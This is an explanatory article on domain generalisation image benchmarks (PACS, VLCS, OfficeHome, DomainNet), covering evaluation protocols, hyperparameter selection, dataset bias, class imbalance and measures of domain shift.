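# Domain generalisation benchmarks (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet) and how well they represent real-world variation

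## What a domain generalisation benchmark measures

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. Researchers study it mainly with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and they compare methods on a few public datasets. PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet are among the most widely used.

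PACS is named after its four image styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), which all cover the same seven classes, including dogs and guitars. A researcher trains a classifier on the photographs, paintings and cartoons, then measures its accuracy on the sketches. People can label the sketches without practice, but a network that separates dogs from guitars mostly by fur texture and wood colour may do badly, because a pencil sketch has neither. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset and gave a practical motive for it: photographs are plentiful, but some styles of art may have too few examples in existence to train a good model.

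### The formal problem

A domain is a set of images that share a source or style. Researchers treat these images and their labels as samples from one joint probability distribution $P(X, Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. Two domains can therefore differ in how the images look, how common each class is, or which label belongs to a given image. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions that a model's training and test data come from.

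Suppose there are $d$ source domains, with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_d$, and a labelled training set from each. There is also a target domain, whose distribution $P_{d+1}$ differs from all the others and from which the researcher has nothing at all. The problem, in the form that Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, give it, is to find a classifier $f$ from the $d$ training sets alone that has the lowest expected loss on the target:

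$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{d+1}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions. If it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expectation is the error rate, and the accuracy reported in benchmark tables is one minus that rate. For PACS, $d$ is 3 and the sketches are samples from $P_4$.

The formula does not relate $P_{d+1}$ to the other distributions, but source data can only help if they are related. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) describes the required relation as an invariance, a regularity that holds in both the source domains and the target, and points out that nobody can test for it in advance.

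The founding work made the more specific assumption that each domain's distribution is an independent draw from one distribution over distributions, $\mu$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, trace the formal problem to a 2011 paper on blood tests and the name to *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013). Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) give a fuller account of the blood-test work in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. A laboratory has cell measurements from past patients, with the relevant cells marked by hand, and wants to mark them automatically for the next patient. Each patient is a domain, so the next patient is assumed to be another draw from $\mu$. This assumption is natural for patients, but it is harder to say what population photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches are a random sample of.

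The assumption makes it possible to bound the gap between average error over the $M$ observed domains and average error over all the domains $\mu$ could produce. Wang and colleagues reproduce such a bound for one family of classifiers. Part of the bound shrinks as each domain gains images. Another part is of order $1/\sqrt{M}$ and shrinks only as the number of domains grows, so adding ten thousand images to an existing cartoon domain would not reduce it.

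### Domain adaptation and corruption robustness

The advantage of domain adaptation over domain generalisation is that the researcher has images from the target domain during training, usually without labels. In the running example, these would be unlabelled sketches. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) gives the example of a penalty that pushes the network's internal features towards the same mean and variance on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. In domain generalisation, the same penalty can only pull the source domains towards one another, in the hope that the target domain's features will also match.

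The limits on using target data have become stricter over time. Blanchard and colleagues' classifier takes the whole unlabelled test sample as input, along with the item it has to label. In the usual protocol for the image benchmarks, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the trained model is tested directly on the target domain without any adaptation.

Corruption robustness starts from a single training distribution $D$. The test images come from the same distribution, but a program has degraded them with noise, blur, artificial fog and the like. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as

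$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

which is the classifier's accuracy on images $c(x)$, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions. The average matters, because work on adversarial attacks looks instead at the worst small change an opponent could find for a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C on this definition, by corrupting photographs from ImageNet, the standard dataset for training image classifiers.

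Corruption tests such as ImageNet-C differ from benchmarks such as PACS in two ways. They alter existing photographs, so adding fog to a photograph of a dog leaves the pose and background unchanged, whereas a sketch of a dog is a different picture. They also do not supply several labelled source domains from which a method could learn what tends to change. The literature still treats the two as related. Zhou and colleagues relate corruption robustness to domain generalisation from a single source, and Mucsányi and colleagues list both PACS and ImageNet-C as domain generalisation benchmarks.

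### From a pretrained network to a score

The plainest way to train on several domains is to pool them. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all $n$ source images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

and makes no use of the fact that some are paintings and some are photographs. Purpose-built methods add something to this, for instance a penalty on features that differ between domains. ERM is the baseline for all of them, and a stubborn one: Li and colleagues already found in 2017 that pooled training of a deep network matched or beat earlier specialised methods.

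Researchers almost always start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet (pretraining), which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. They then continue training it on the benchmark's source domains (fine-tuning). Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the formal definition of domain generalisation does not mention pretrained weights, and that PACS and VLCS are too small to train a network from scratch.

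How much of a benchmark score comes from pretraining depends on the dataset and the target domain. Yu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the network's last layer on the benchmark and leaves the features learned from ImageNet unchanged. With PACS photographs as the target, the probe reached 97.7% and full fine-tuning 97.4%, so learning new features from paintings, cartoons and sketches did not improve accuracy. With sketches as the target, the probe reached 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. On OfficeHome, the probe averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%.

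Yu and colleagues interpret this as data leakage, because ImageNet is full of photographs and so a photographic target was never really unseen. Fine-tuning can also damage good features, which would produce some of the same pattern. Their other comparison is harder to explain away. When they replaced the usual starting weights with weights learned from unlabelled images, fine-tuned accuracy on OfficeHome fell from 65.5% to 57.3%. At least part of the score therefore depends on the choice of starting weights.

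The standard protocol is leave-one-domain-out. In the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fixed in their DomainBed software, it runs like this for PACS:

1. Split each of the four domains at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Take a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Replace its final layer with a new one that has seven outputs, one per class.
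3. Put the sketches aside. Fine-tune the whole network on the large parts of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, varying the images with random crops, flips and colour changes.
4. Do this 20 times, each time with different hyperparameters: the settings, such as learning rate and batch size, that someone has to fix before training. Keep one of the 20 models according to a selection rule.
5. Run that model on the large part of the sketches and record its accuracy.
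6. Go back to the pretrained network and repeat with cartoons as the target, then paintings, then photographs.
7. Average the four accuracies.

DomainBed repeats all of this three times with new random choices, so one method's score on PACS takes 240 training runs. Recent work follows the same general procedure. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 5,000 training steps per run, or 15,000 on the much larger DomainNet. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also reserves 20% of each source domain and averages over three random seeds.

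For ERM, with hyperparameters chosen on source images only, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained these figures:

| Target domain | Source domains | Accuracy on target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | art painting, cartoon, sketch | 97.2 |
| Art painting | photo, cartoon, sketch | 84.7 |
| Cartoon | photo, art painting, sketch | 80.8 |
| Sketch | photo, art painting, cartoon | 79.3 |
| Mean | | 85.5 |

A paper's main table usually reports the average, here 85.5. This average describes a training procedure rather than a single network, because each of the four accuracies comes from a network trained on a different set of source domains. It also gives every domain equal weight, although PACS has 3,929 sketches and only 1,670 photographs. Zhou and colleagues note that some researchers instead report accuracy on the worst domain, which is 79.3 for the same procedure.

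### Choosing hyperparameters without target data

The most awkward part of the protocol is in step 4, where researchers must choose hyperparameters without using the test domain. In ordinary supervised learning, they tune hyperparameters on a validation set, a batch of labelled images held back from training that resembles the test data. Here the test data come from a domain the researcher is not supposed to have seen, and good results on familiar domains are a poor guide to its difficulty. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) reports experiments on PACS with a smaller network and short training runs, in which the selected settings scored about 94% on held-back source images and about 74% on the targets. A gap of that size would be harmless if the same settings came out best on both, but nobody can check that without target labels.

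Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three selection rules. Training-domain validation keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the source domains: in the example, held-back photographs, paintings and cartoons. It assumes that source and target are similar enough for the ranking to carry over. The theoretical support is a bound from work on domain adaptation, which Wang and colleagues set out as

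$$\epsilon_{T}(f)\;\le\;\epsilon_{S}(f)+\mathrm{div}(S,T)+\lambda$$

A classifier's error on the target $T$ is at most the sum of its error on the source $S$, a measure of how much the two sets of images differ, and the error that the best single classifier would make on both together. Validation on source images addresses only the first term. If the two sets differ greatly, the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

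Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task on a smaller scale by holding out one source domain for tuning. The overall protocol has the same name, but it holds out the target domain for testing. If sketches are the target, the researcher trains on photographs and paintings and validates on cartoons, then repeats this with each of the other source domains held out. The researcher picks the settings with the best average performance and retrains on all three source domains. This relies on Blanchard and colleagues' assumption that source and target domains are drawn from one population, $\mu$, so that success on a held-out source domain predicts success on the target.

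Validating on held-out source domains has not worked better in practice, although it sounds like the better rule. For ERM on PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 83.0% with it, against 85.5% with training-domain validation. Zaveri used two datasets to develop a hybrid, which shortlists candidates by source validation and then chooses among them using held-out source domains, and froze it before testing on 14 target domains from two other datasets. The average gain was 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.0. All 14 selections looked more robust on the source domains, but only five did better on the target. Zaveri suggests, but did not isolate, one possible cause, which is that each trial model trains on one domain fewer than the final model, so the settings that suit the trial may not suit the final run. On a four-domain benchmark such as PACS, the trial model trains on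 two domains instead of three, and even three are a tiny sample from any population.

The last rule is test-domain validation, or the "oracle". The researcher tunes on labelled images from the target domain, here the small part of the sketches. The rule needs no assumption about how the domains are related, because it uses information that the problem withholds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report oracle results (86.7% for ERM on PACS) but do not accept them as a valid way to benchmark. They also limit access to the target domain to one evaluation per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training.

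*Moment Alignment* (2025) instead puts oracle results in its main text, arguing that practitioners would hardly deploy a model without checking it on some target data. That is probably true, but someone who has labelled sketches can also train on them, and then the problem is no longer domain generalisation. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also relies on the oracle, so "accuracy on PACS" can refer to different measurements in different papers. The selection rule alone accounts for the gap between 83.0, 85.5 and 86.7 for one method on one dataset.

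Information about the target domains also leaks into method development in less formal ways, and researchers can limit this but not eliminate it. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a paper that compared several versions of its method by their accuracy on the held-out PACS domains, where averages ranged from 81.1% to 82.9%, and kept the best. They add that later researchers learn something about the target from every published score on a public benchmark, and conclude that a strict evaluation of domain generalisation is close to a contradiction in terms.

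### The argument for larger and more varied benchmarks

Li and colleagues built PACS because earlier sets contained only photographs, and they thought the shifts between those sets were too small to drive progress. Critics now call PACS and similar benchmarks too easy or too narrow as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that most datasets in the field "do not reflect realistic situations". *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes older datasets as covering a narrow range of shifts, which later, larger collections were meant to widen. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images, to indicate general gains in robustness because its corruptions are "diverse and numerous".

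Size means several things in this debate: the number of images, of classes, of domains, and of kinds of shift. PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome each have four domains and between roughly 10,000 and 16,000 images, against six domains and almost 600,000 images in DomainNet. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. The images that a classifier meets in real use vary widely, and in many different ways.
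2. The common benchmarks contain few images, few classes and few domains.
3. Results on them therefore need not carry over to real use.
4. Larger and more varied datasets capture more of the real variation.
5. So researchers should judge robustness on datasets such as DomainNet and ImageNet-C.

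## How the four datasets were made and what they contain

PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet are all smaller than ImageNet. OfficeHome has about 50% more images than PACS, but only about 60 per class in each style, compared with about 357 in PACS. These differences come from how the images were collected, as do several flaws in class balance and labelling that the totals do not show. VLCS, the first of the four, was assembled from existing photo collections two years after a study had cast doubt on how well such collections represent the world.

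### Dataset bias in photo collections

In that study, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros began with a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 random images from each of 12 popular collections and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which collection an image came from. The classifier was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images. Most people in their laboratories got more than 75% right.

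Subject matter explains part of this, since some collections have more city streets and others more countryside. But when Torralba and Efros cropped images from five collections to show only the cars, a classifier still identified which collection a car came from 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101's cars mostly appear from the side, ImageNet has many racing cars, PASCAL VOC shows cars from unusual angles, and in LabelMe small objects often block part of the car.

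Such quirks would matter little if classifiers did not rely on them. Torralba and Efros therefore trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested every one of them on all six. They scored the results with average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain a car above the ones that do not. The mean score was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. These are the figures for the four collections that later became VLCS:

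| Training collection | Tested on SUN09 | Tested on LabelMe | Tested on PASCAL VOC | Tested on Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 16.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 43.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 44.2 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 96.9 |

The classifier trained on Caltech-101 is nearly perfect on Caltech-101 pictures and poor on the other collections. SUN09 is hard for every classifier, including the one trained on it. A low score can therefore mean that two collections differ or just that the test pictures are difficult, and a benchmark made from these collections does not separate these two causes.

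Torralba and Efros suggest four causes of dataset bias. Selection bias comes from which pictures are included, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Capture bias comes from how people take the pictures. For example, Torralba and Efros noticed that an image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) includes both the camera and the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting in capture bias. Label bias arises because categories have vague boundaries, so one person writes "grass" and another "lawn".

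Negative set bias is bias in the pictures that do not show the object. A classifier learns what a boat is partly from pictures without boats, and if none of those contain water, it can rely on recognising water instead of the boat. To measure the effect, Torralba and Efros tested detectors on each collection's own cars but drew the pictures without cars from all six collections. Detection scores fell by 16% to 20% on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC. Scores did not fall on ImageNet, which has very varied negatives, or on Caltech-101, which Torralba and Efros thought was too easy.

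They also estimated that, for a car detector tested on PASCAL VOC, one LabelMe training example was worth about 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC example. Because accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the amount of data, they estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL VOC examples would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples. This was an early sign that dataset size alone can mislead, because how much an image adds depends heavily on its source.

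Torralba and Efros regarded all the collections as attempts to represent one domain, "our visual world", rather than as separate domains, and they considered the differences between them defects. They saw no way to measure these defects directly, because that would require comparing a collection with the visual world itself, and any sample of that world would be another dataset with possible biases of its own. Claims that a benchmark is realistic are hard to test for the same reason.

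### VLCS

Fang, Xu and Rockmore (2013), in *Unbiased Metric Learning*, turned these defects into a test. They wanted to train a classifier that works on a photo collection it has never seen, despite the biases in the collections it learned from. Their method learns a measure of similarity that treats pictures of the same kind of object as neighbours even if they come from different collections. They chose among versions of this measure using pictures from web searches, which have unreliable labels but do not come from the target collection.

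VLCS combines four existing collections (PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09) and keeps the five classes they all share: bird, car, chair, dog and person. Each collection is one domain, and all four consist of photographs. *Bringing Equity to Classification* (2023) gives the total as 10,729 images.

The collections had different purposes. Researchers at Caltech found the images for Caltech-101 through Google and filtered them by hand, leaving mostly single objects in the middle of the frame. LabelMe's makers wanted complex scenes with many objects. PASCAL VOC was a response to lax standards for training and testing, and SUN09 was one of a later group of large datasets collected from the internet. The shift from Caltech-101 to SUN09 is therefore largely from single, centred objects to scenes in which the object may be small, off-centre or half hidden.

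The five classes differ greatly in size. Pictures of people make up 45% of VLCS. SUN09 has 1,261 pictures of people but only 21 of birds and 31 of dogs, and LabelMe has 43 of dogs. Ordinary accuracy counts every image equally, so a program that always answered "person" would score 61% with Caltech-101 as the target domain and about 48% on average over the four targets. If the five classes were equal in size, it would score 20%.

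Caltech-101 is also an unusual domain. Its 67 dogs and 123 cars in VLCS exactly match the sizes of its original categories "dalmatian" and "car side", so the dogs are apparently all dalmatians and the cars all seen from the side. Its 870 people match two categories of 435 face photographs each, the second of which contains close-cropped versions of the first. If the people come from these categories, most of the domain consists of near duplicates. Torralba and Efros had already written that Caltech-101 "should have been retired long ago", but it determines a quarter of the average VLCS score.

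VLCS attaches one label to each image, but images from its scene collections can fit more than one. A street photograph from LabelMe, for example, can easily show both a car and a pedestrian. If the label is "car" and a classifier predicts "person", the prediction counts as an error even though the picture does show a person. Some of the errors on VLCS must come from cases like this, and no domain generalisation method could eliminate them.

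### PACS

Torralba and Efros described a cycle going back to the 1970s in which researchers reject existing datasets as biased, then build new ones that turn out to have much the same biases in another form. PACS fits this pattern. Li and colleagues were dissatisfied with photo-only datasets such as VLCS and wanted domains that differ in how abstractly they depict an object.

Li and colleagues built PACS from four sources. Caltech-256, a successor to Caltech-101, provided photographs. Sketchy, which pairs photographs with drawings, provided both. TU-Berlin provided sketches by people with no particular training in drawing, and Google Images provided art paintings, cartoons and more photographs. Li and colleagues kept only the classes common to all four sources, which left seven: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The short list therefore depends partly on what the older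 collections happened to cover. In their description of the dataset, Li and colleagues do not explain how they filtered the search results or checked the labels.

PACS has 9,991 images: 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Its classes are more balanced than those in VLCS, except among the sketches, which include 816 of horses, 160 of people and 80 of houses. TU-Berlin has 80 drawings per category, which suggests that the house sketches come from TU-Berlin alone, while the animal sketches also come from Sketchy.

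People are the largest class among the photographs and houses the second largest. Together they account for 43% of the photographs but 6% of the sketches. When sketches are the target domain, both the image style and the class frequencies therefore change. Accuracy on the sketches depends mostly on the four animal classes and the guitar class, and a model that misclassified every sketched house would lose only about two percentage points.

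Li and colleagues measured a larger shift between the domains of PACS than between those of VLCS. *Bringing Equity to Classification* likewise describes the domains of VLCS as harder to tell apart. It adds that PACS and OfficeHome have similar, style-based shifts, but OfficeHome has almost ten times as many classes.

### OfficeHome

Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) built OfficeHome to test a method of domain adaptation, not domain generalisation, in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The usual datasets for adaptation dated from before deep learning became popular. The best known, Office, had about 4,100 images in 31 classes, which they considered too few to train and judge a deep network.

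They chose 65 classes of everyday objects, such as alarm clocks and beds, and four domains:

- Art covers paintings, sketches and ornamental depictions. These came from sites such as DeviantArt.
- Clipart came from several clipart websites.
- Product consists of objects without a background. The images came exclusively from Amazon, where the authors collected them with web crawlers.
- Real-World contains photographs taken with ordinary cameras, from sites such as Flickr.

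Venkateswara and colleagues then filtered the images by hand for quality, size and content. They do not report how many images they discarded or whether a second person checked the labels. They write that the main obstacle was finding enough public-domain images of every object in all four domains.

OfficeHome and PACS divide images into domains differently. OfficeHome's Art domain includes both pencil sketches and oil paintings, while PACS puts sketches and paintings in separate domains. PACS has one domain for photographs, but OfficeHome has two because it separates product photographs on a white background from snapshots. Dataset makers choose how to divide images into domains, so two benchmarks with four domains each do not necessarily cover the same amount of variation.

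*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) gives the exact size of OfficeHome as 15,588 images and repeats the original paper's statement that each class has about 70 images on average. The 65 classes actually average 240 images each, or 60 per domain, so 70 is wrong as a class total and somewhat too high as an average per domain. Clipart has 4,365 images, Product 4,439 and Real-World 4,357, which is 67 or 68 per class in each. Art lowers the average because it has only 2,427 images, or 37 per class.

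Some classes are much smaller, with as few as 15 images in Art, 23 in Real-World, 38 in Product and 39 in Clipart. Under the usual 80/20 split, a class with 15 images has about 12 for training and three for validation, so one validation error changes its accuracy by about 33 percentage points. No class has more than 99 images in any domain, so none dominates the dataset as the person class does in VLCS.

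The images also vary widely in resolution, from 18 by 18 pixels for the smallest clipart image to 6,500 by 4,900 for the largest photograph. DomainBed resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which enlarges the smallest ones and makes them blurry.

Venkateswara and colleagues also report the accuracy of a simple classifier trained and tested within each domain, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 66.4% on Product, 59.7% on Real-World, 54.0% on Clipart and 45.0% on Art. The low accuracy on Art therefore cannot be due to a shift between domains. Art's small number of examples and mixture of media probably contribute.

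### DomainNet

DomainNet also comes from research on domain adaptation. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built it for adaptation from several source domains at once. They argued that some existing datasets left little room for improvement, with accuracies of about 90% on Office and 99% on a set of handwritten and printed digits, and that most covered a narrow setting, such as an office, a home or a museum.

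DomainNet has six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images and sketches. The images for five of these came from several image search engines, using queries that combined a class name with a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting". The searches returned 1.2 million images, many of which did not match the query. Twenty hired annotators then filtered the images. Two of them checked each image, and it was kept only if both accepted it. This left about 423,500 images, roughly a third.

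The annotators spent about 2,500 hours filtering the images. If two people looked at each of the 1.2 million images, they had less than four seconds per look. That is long enough to see that a picture contains no aeroplane, but it may not be enough to judge whether a picture is a painting or a photograph of one, and some photographs remain in the domains meant for drawings and paintings. Still, this is the most careful filtering described for any of the four datasets.

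The quick drawings come from Quick, Draw!, an online game by Google in which players sketch a given word while a neural network tries to guess it. The game stores each drawing as a series of timed points. Peng and colleagues joined the points of each stroke with smooth curves and took 500 drawings for each class, 172,500 in all. They don't mention having annotators check these drawings. The drawings make up 29% of the dataset, and many are just a few lines on a white background.

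The game also appears to have supplied the class list. DomainNet has 345 classes, as does the public set of Quick, Draw! drawings, and some make little sense except as drawing prompts, such as "squiggle", "zigzag", "line", "animal migration" and "The Mona Lisa". Peng and colleagues sort the classes into 24 groups, from furniture and mammals to tools, food and shapes. Most of the classes are ordinary objects, and many also occur in ImageNet in some form. A later benchmark, described on its page *Datasets*, uses only the 100 DomainNet classes whose meaning overlaps least with ImageNet's, which leaves 153,696 images.

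Several classes overlap, such as "cup", "mug" and "coffee cup"; "bus" and "school bus"; "cake" and "birthday cake"; and "beard", "goatee" and "moustache". A photograph of a school bus is also a photograph of a bus, but only one label counts as correct. This is label bias in Torralba and Efros's sense, and it hardly arises with the seven classes of PACS. Benchmarks with more classes are harder partly because the boundaries between classes are less clear.

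Keyword search makes class sizes uneven. A search for "nail painting" returns many pictures of manicures, which may be why "nail", which Peng and colleagues list under tools and office supplies, has 838 paintings and only 23 sketches. More generally, the number of images in a class reflects what people like to depict and post online. There are 901 paintings of snowmen and 10 of floor lamps. Apples have 445 paintings but 54 real images, and angels have 504 paintings and 31 real images. Only the quick drawings are balanced, because Peng and colleagues fixed the number per class. As in PACS, a change of domain therefore also changes how common each class is.

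Infographics are the hardest DomainNet domain to label, because an infographic usually combines text, charts and several small pictures, which a single word describes badly. When Peng and colleagues trained a large network on infographics and tested it on others from the same domain, it got only 36.1% right, compared with 81.3% when they trained and tested on real images. A low score with infographics as the target domain therefore reflects this difficulty as well as the domain shift.

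Published totals for DomainNet differ. A table in the paper that compares it with older datasets lists 569,010 images, but the text gives 423,500 filtered images and 172,500 drawings, which add up to about 596,000. The appendix gives an average of 1,728 images per class, which also comes to about 596,000 for 345 classes, and the counts for the six domains add up to 596,010. The table's figure is therefore almost certainly a typing error with two digits swapped.

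Later work on domain generalisation, including Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's, uses a version of DomainNet with 586,575 images. This appears to be a cleaned version that the makers released afterwards, with 9,435 (1.6%) fewer images than the original. The difference should not affect comparisons between methods much, but it means "DomainNet" refers to two slightly different test sets.

### The four datasets compared

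The last column of the table shows the average number of pictures of one class in one domain, such as cartoons of giraffes. This is the total number of pictures divided by the number of classes and the number of domains.

| Dataset | Classes | Domains | Total images | Images per domain | Average per class in each domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 5 | 4 | 10,729 | PASCAL VOC 3,376; LabelMe 2,656; Caltech-101 1,415; SUN09 3,282 | 536 |
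| PACS | 7 | 4 | 9,991 | photo 1,670; art painting 2,048; cartoon 2,344; sketch 3,929 | 357 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 4 | 15,588 | Art 2,427; Clipart 4,365; Product 4,439; Real-World 4,357 | 60 |
| DomainNet, original | 345 | 6 | 596,010 | clipart 48,837; infographic 53,201; painting 75,759; quick drawing 172,500; real 175,327; sketch 70,386 | 288 |
| DomainNet, cleaned | 345 | 6 | 586,575 | | 283 |

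DomainNet has about 60 times as many images as PACS, but they are spread over 49 times as many classes and two more domains, so it has fewer images per class in each domain. VLCS, the second smallest dataset by total, has the most images by this measure. Nearly all of DomainNet's extra size comes from covering more classes. This added breadth is valuable, but any objection that PACS has too few images per class in each domain also applies to DomainNet.

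OfficeHome has the fewest images per class and domain, at 60, although it has more images in total than VLCS or PACS. Training on three of its domains therefore provides only around 140 to 160 images of each object before the test on the fourth. That may be too little data to improve on the features learned from ImageNet, which could explain why linear probing beat full fine-tuning on OfficeHome in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

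Averages hide how few images some classes have in the unbalanced datasets, and ranking the datasets by their smallest class within a single domain changes the order again. That class has 10 images in DomainNet (paintings of floor lamps), 15 in OfficeHome (a class in the Art domain), 21 in VLCS (birds in SUN09) and 80 in PACS (sketches of houses), even though PACS has the fewest images overall.

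## How large the shifts are and what kind they are

Image counts do not measure how much the domains in a dataset differ. A million photographs from two nearly identical cameras would contain almost no shift. Researchers have mostly measured shifts either by comparing the images of two domains, usually through features computed by a pretrained network, or by comparing a classifier's accuracy inside and outside its training domains. The two methods can give conflicting results, and neither shows what kind of shift a dataset contains.

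### Distances between domains

Li and colleagues used both methods to argue that PACS has larger shifts than VLCS. Their distance between source and target domains is

$$D_{\text{shift}}(D^s,D^t)=\frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KLD}\left(D^s_i\,\|\,D^t_j\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of source domains, $m$ is the number of target domains (one, in the usual protocol), and $\lambda_i$ is a weight that corrects for source domains of unequal size. KLD is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $p$ puts weight where $q$ puts little.

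The formula needs a probability distribution for each domain. To get one, Li and colleagues ran the domain's images through a pretrained network, averaged the features from a late layer, and rescaled the average into positive numbers that add up to one. The divergence was much higher for PACS than for VLCS. When they plotted the features of individual images, the PACS images formed separate clusters by domain, while the VLCS domains largely overlapped.

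This measure uses only one average per domain, so it misses differences in how varied the images are. The average also depends on what the images show. People and houses are much more common among the PACS photographs than among the sketches, so some of the divergence probably comes from subject matter rather than style.

Venkateswara and colleagues used a different measure for OfficeHome, the A-distance. It works like the Name That Dataset game with two collections: train a classifier to tell which of two domains an image comes from, measure its error rate $\epsilon$ on new images, and compute

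$$d_A = 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

If the classifier can only guess, its error rate $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the distance is $2(1-1)=0$. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the distance is $2(1-0.1)=1.8$. A classifier that makes no errors gives the maximum distance of 2.

Venkateswara and colleagues trained a linear classifier on network features and estimated its error by five-fold cross-validation. The distance between the same two domains changed with the network, and was smallest for features from their own adaptation method, which trains a network to represent both domains alike. An A-distance therefore describes how far apart two domains are in a particular network's features, so A-distances for different datasets are comparable only if they use the same features.

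Another limitation is that most domains in these benchmarks are easy to tell apart. *PAS* (2026) gives A-distances for four DomainNet domains, using features from a ResNet-101 network. They range from 1.64 for clipart and sketches to 1.82 for real images and sketches, which means a classifier trained to tell the two domains apart has an error rate of about 9% and 4.5%, respectively. Every pair is close to the maximum of 2, so the scores differ little between pairs. Across the 12 combinations of source and target, closer domains tended to give higher accuracy after domain adaptation, but the correlation was only 0.50.

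A distance of this kind is also the same in both directions, so it cannot predict how accuracy changes when the training and test domains are swapped. When Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on DomainNet's real images, it labelled 22.2% of the infographics correctly. When they trained it on infographics, it labelled 44.0% of the real images correctly.

### Drops in accuracy

Li and colleagues also compared the datasets by the drop from in-domain to cross-domain accuracy. In-domain accuracy is a model's accuracy on a domain after training on other images from that domain. Cross-domain accuracy is its accuracy on a held-out domain after training on all the source domains together. The average drop was 20.2 percentage points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS.

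The contrast is much smaller in the scores alone. With AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, pooled training reached 67.0% on PACS and 72.0% on VLCS, a difference of five points. Adding the drops back gives in-domain accuracy of about 87% for PACS and 82% for VLCS. VLCS images are therefore harder to classify even without a shift, which fits with many of them showing more than one object.

DomainNet has a more extreme case. *Federated Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that models do worst on infographics and quick drawings, and attributes this mainly to a large domain shift. Peng and colleagues' scores seem to support this. After training on the other five domains, their baseline reached 13.0% on infographics and 13.3% on quick drawings. But when they trained a ResNet-101 on 70% of a domain's images and tested it on the rest, which they call the "oracle" test, it reached 66.8%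 on quick drawings and only 34.5% on infographics.

Subtracting 13.0 from 34.5 may not isolate the effect of the shift, because the two scores probably come from different networks. Peng and colleagues do not state which network produced the 13.0, but a ResNet-101 is unlikely, since it reached 22.2% on infographics after training on real images alone. AlexNet fits the pooled scores better. The table below therefore uses ResNet-101 for both figures. Peng and colleagues report cross-domain results for this network with one source domain at a time, so the table shows the best of the five sources for each target.

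| Target domain | Best single source | Cross-domain accuracy (%) | In-domain accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Share of in-domain accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawing | clipart | 11.2 | 66.8 | 55.6 | 83% |
| Infographic | real | 22.2 | 34.5 | 12.3 | 36% |
| Sketch | clipart | 41.0 | 60.7 | 19.7 | 32% |
| Clipart | real | 48.4 | 69.3 | 20.9 | 30% |
| Painting | real | 49.4 | 66.3 | 16.9 | 25% |
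| Real | painting | 54.5 | 80.1 | 25.6 | 32% |

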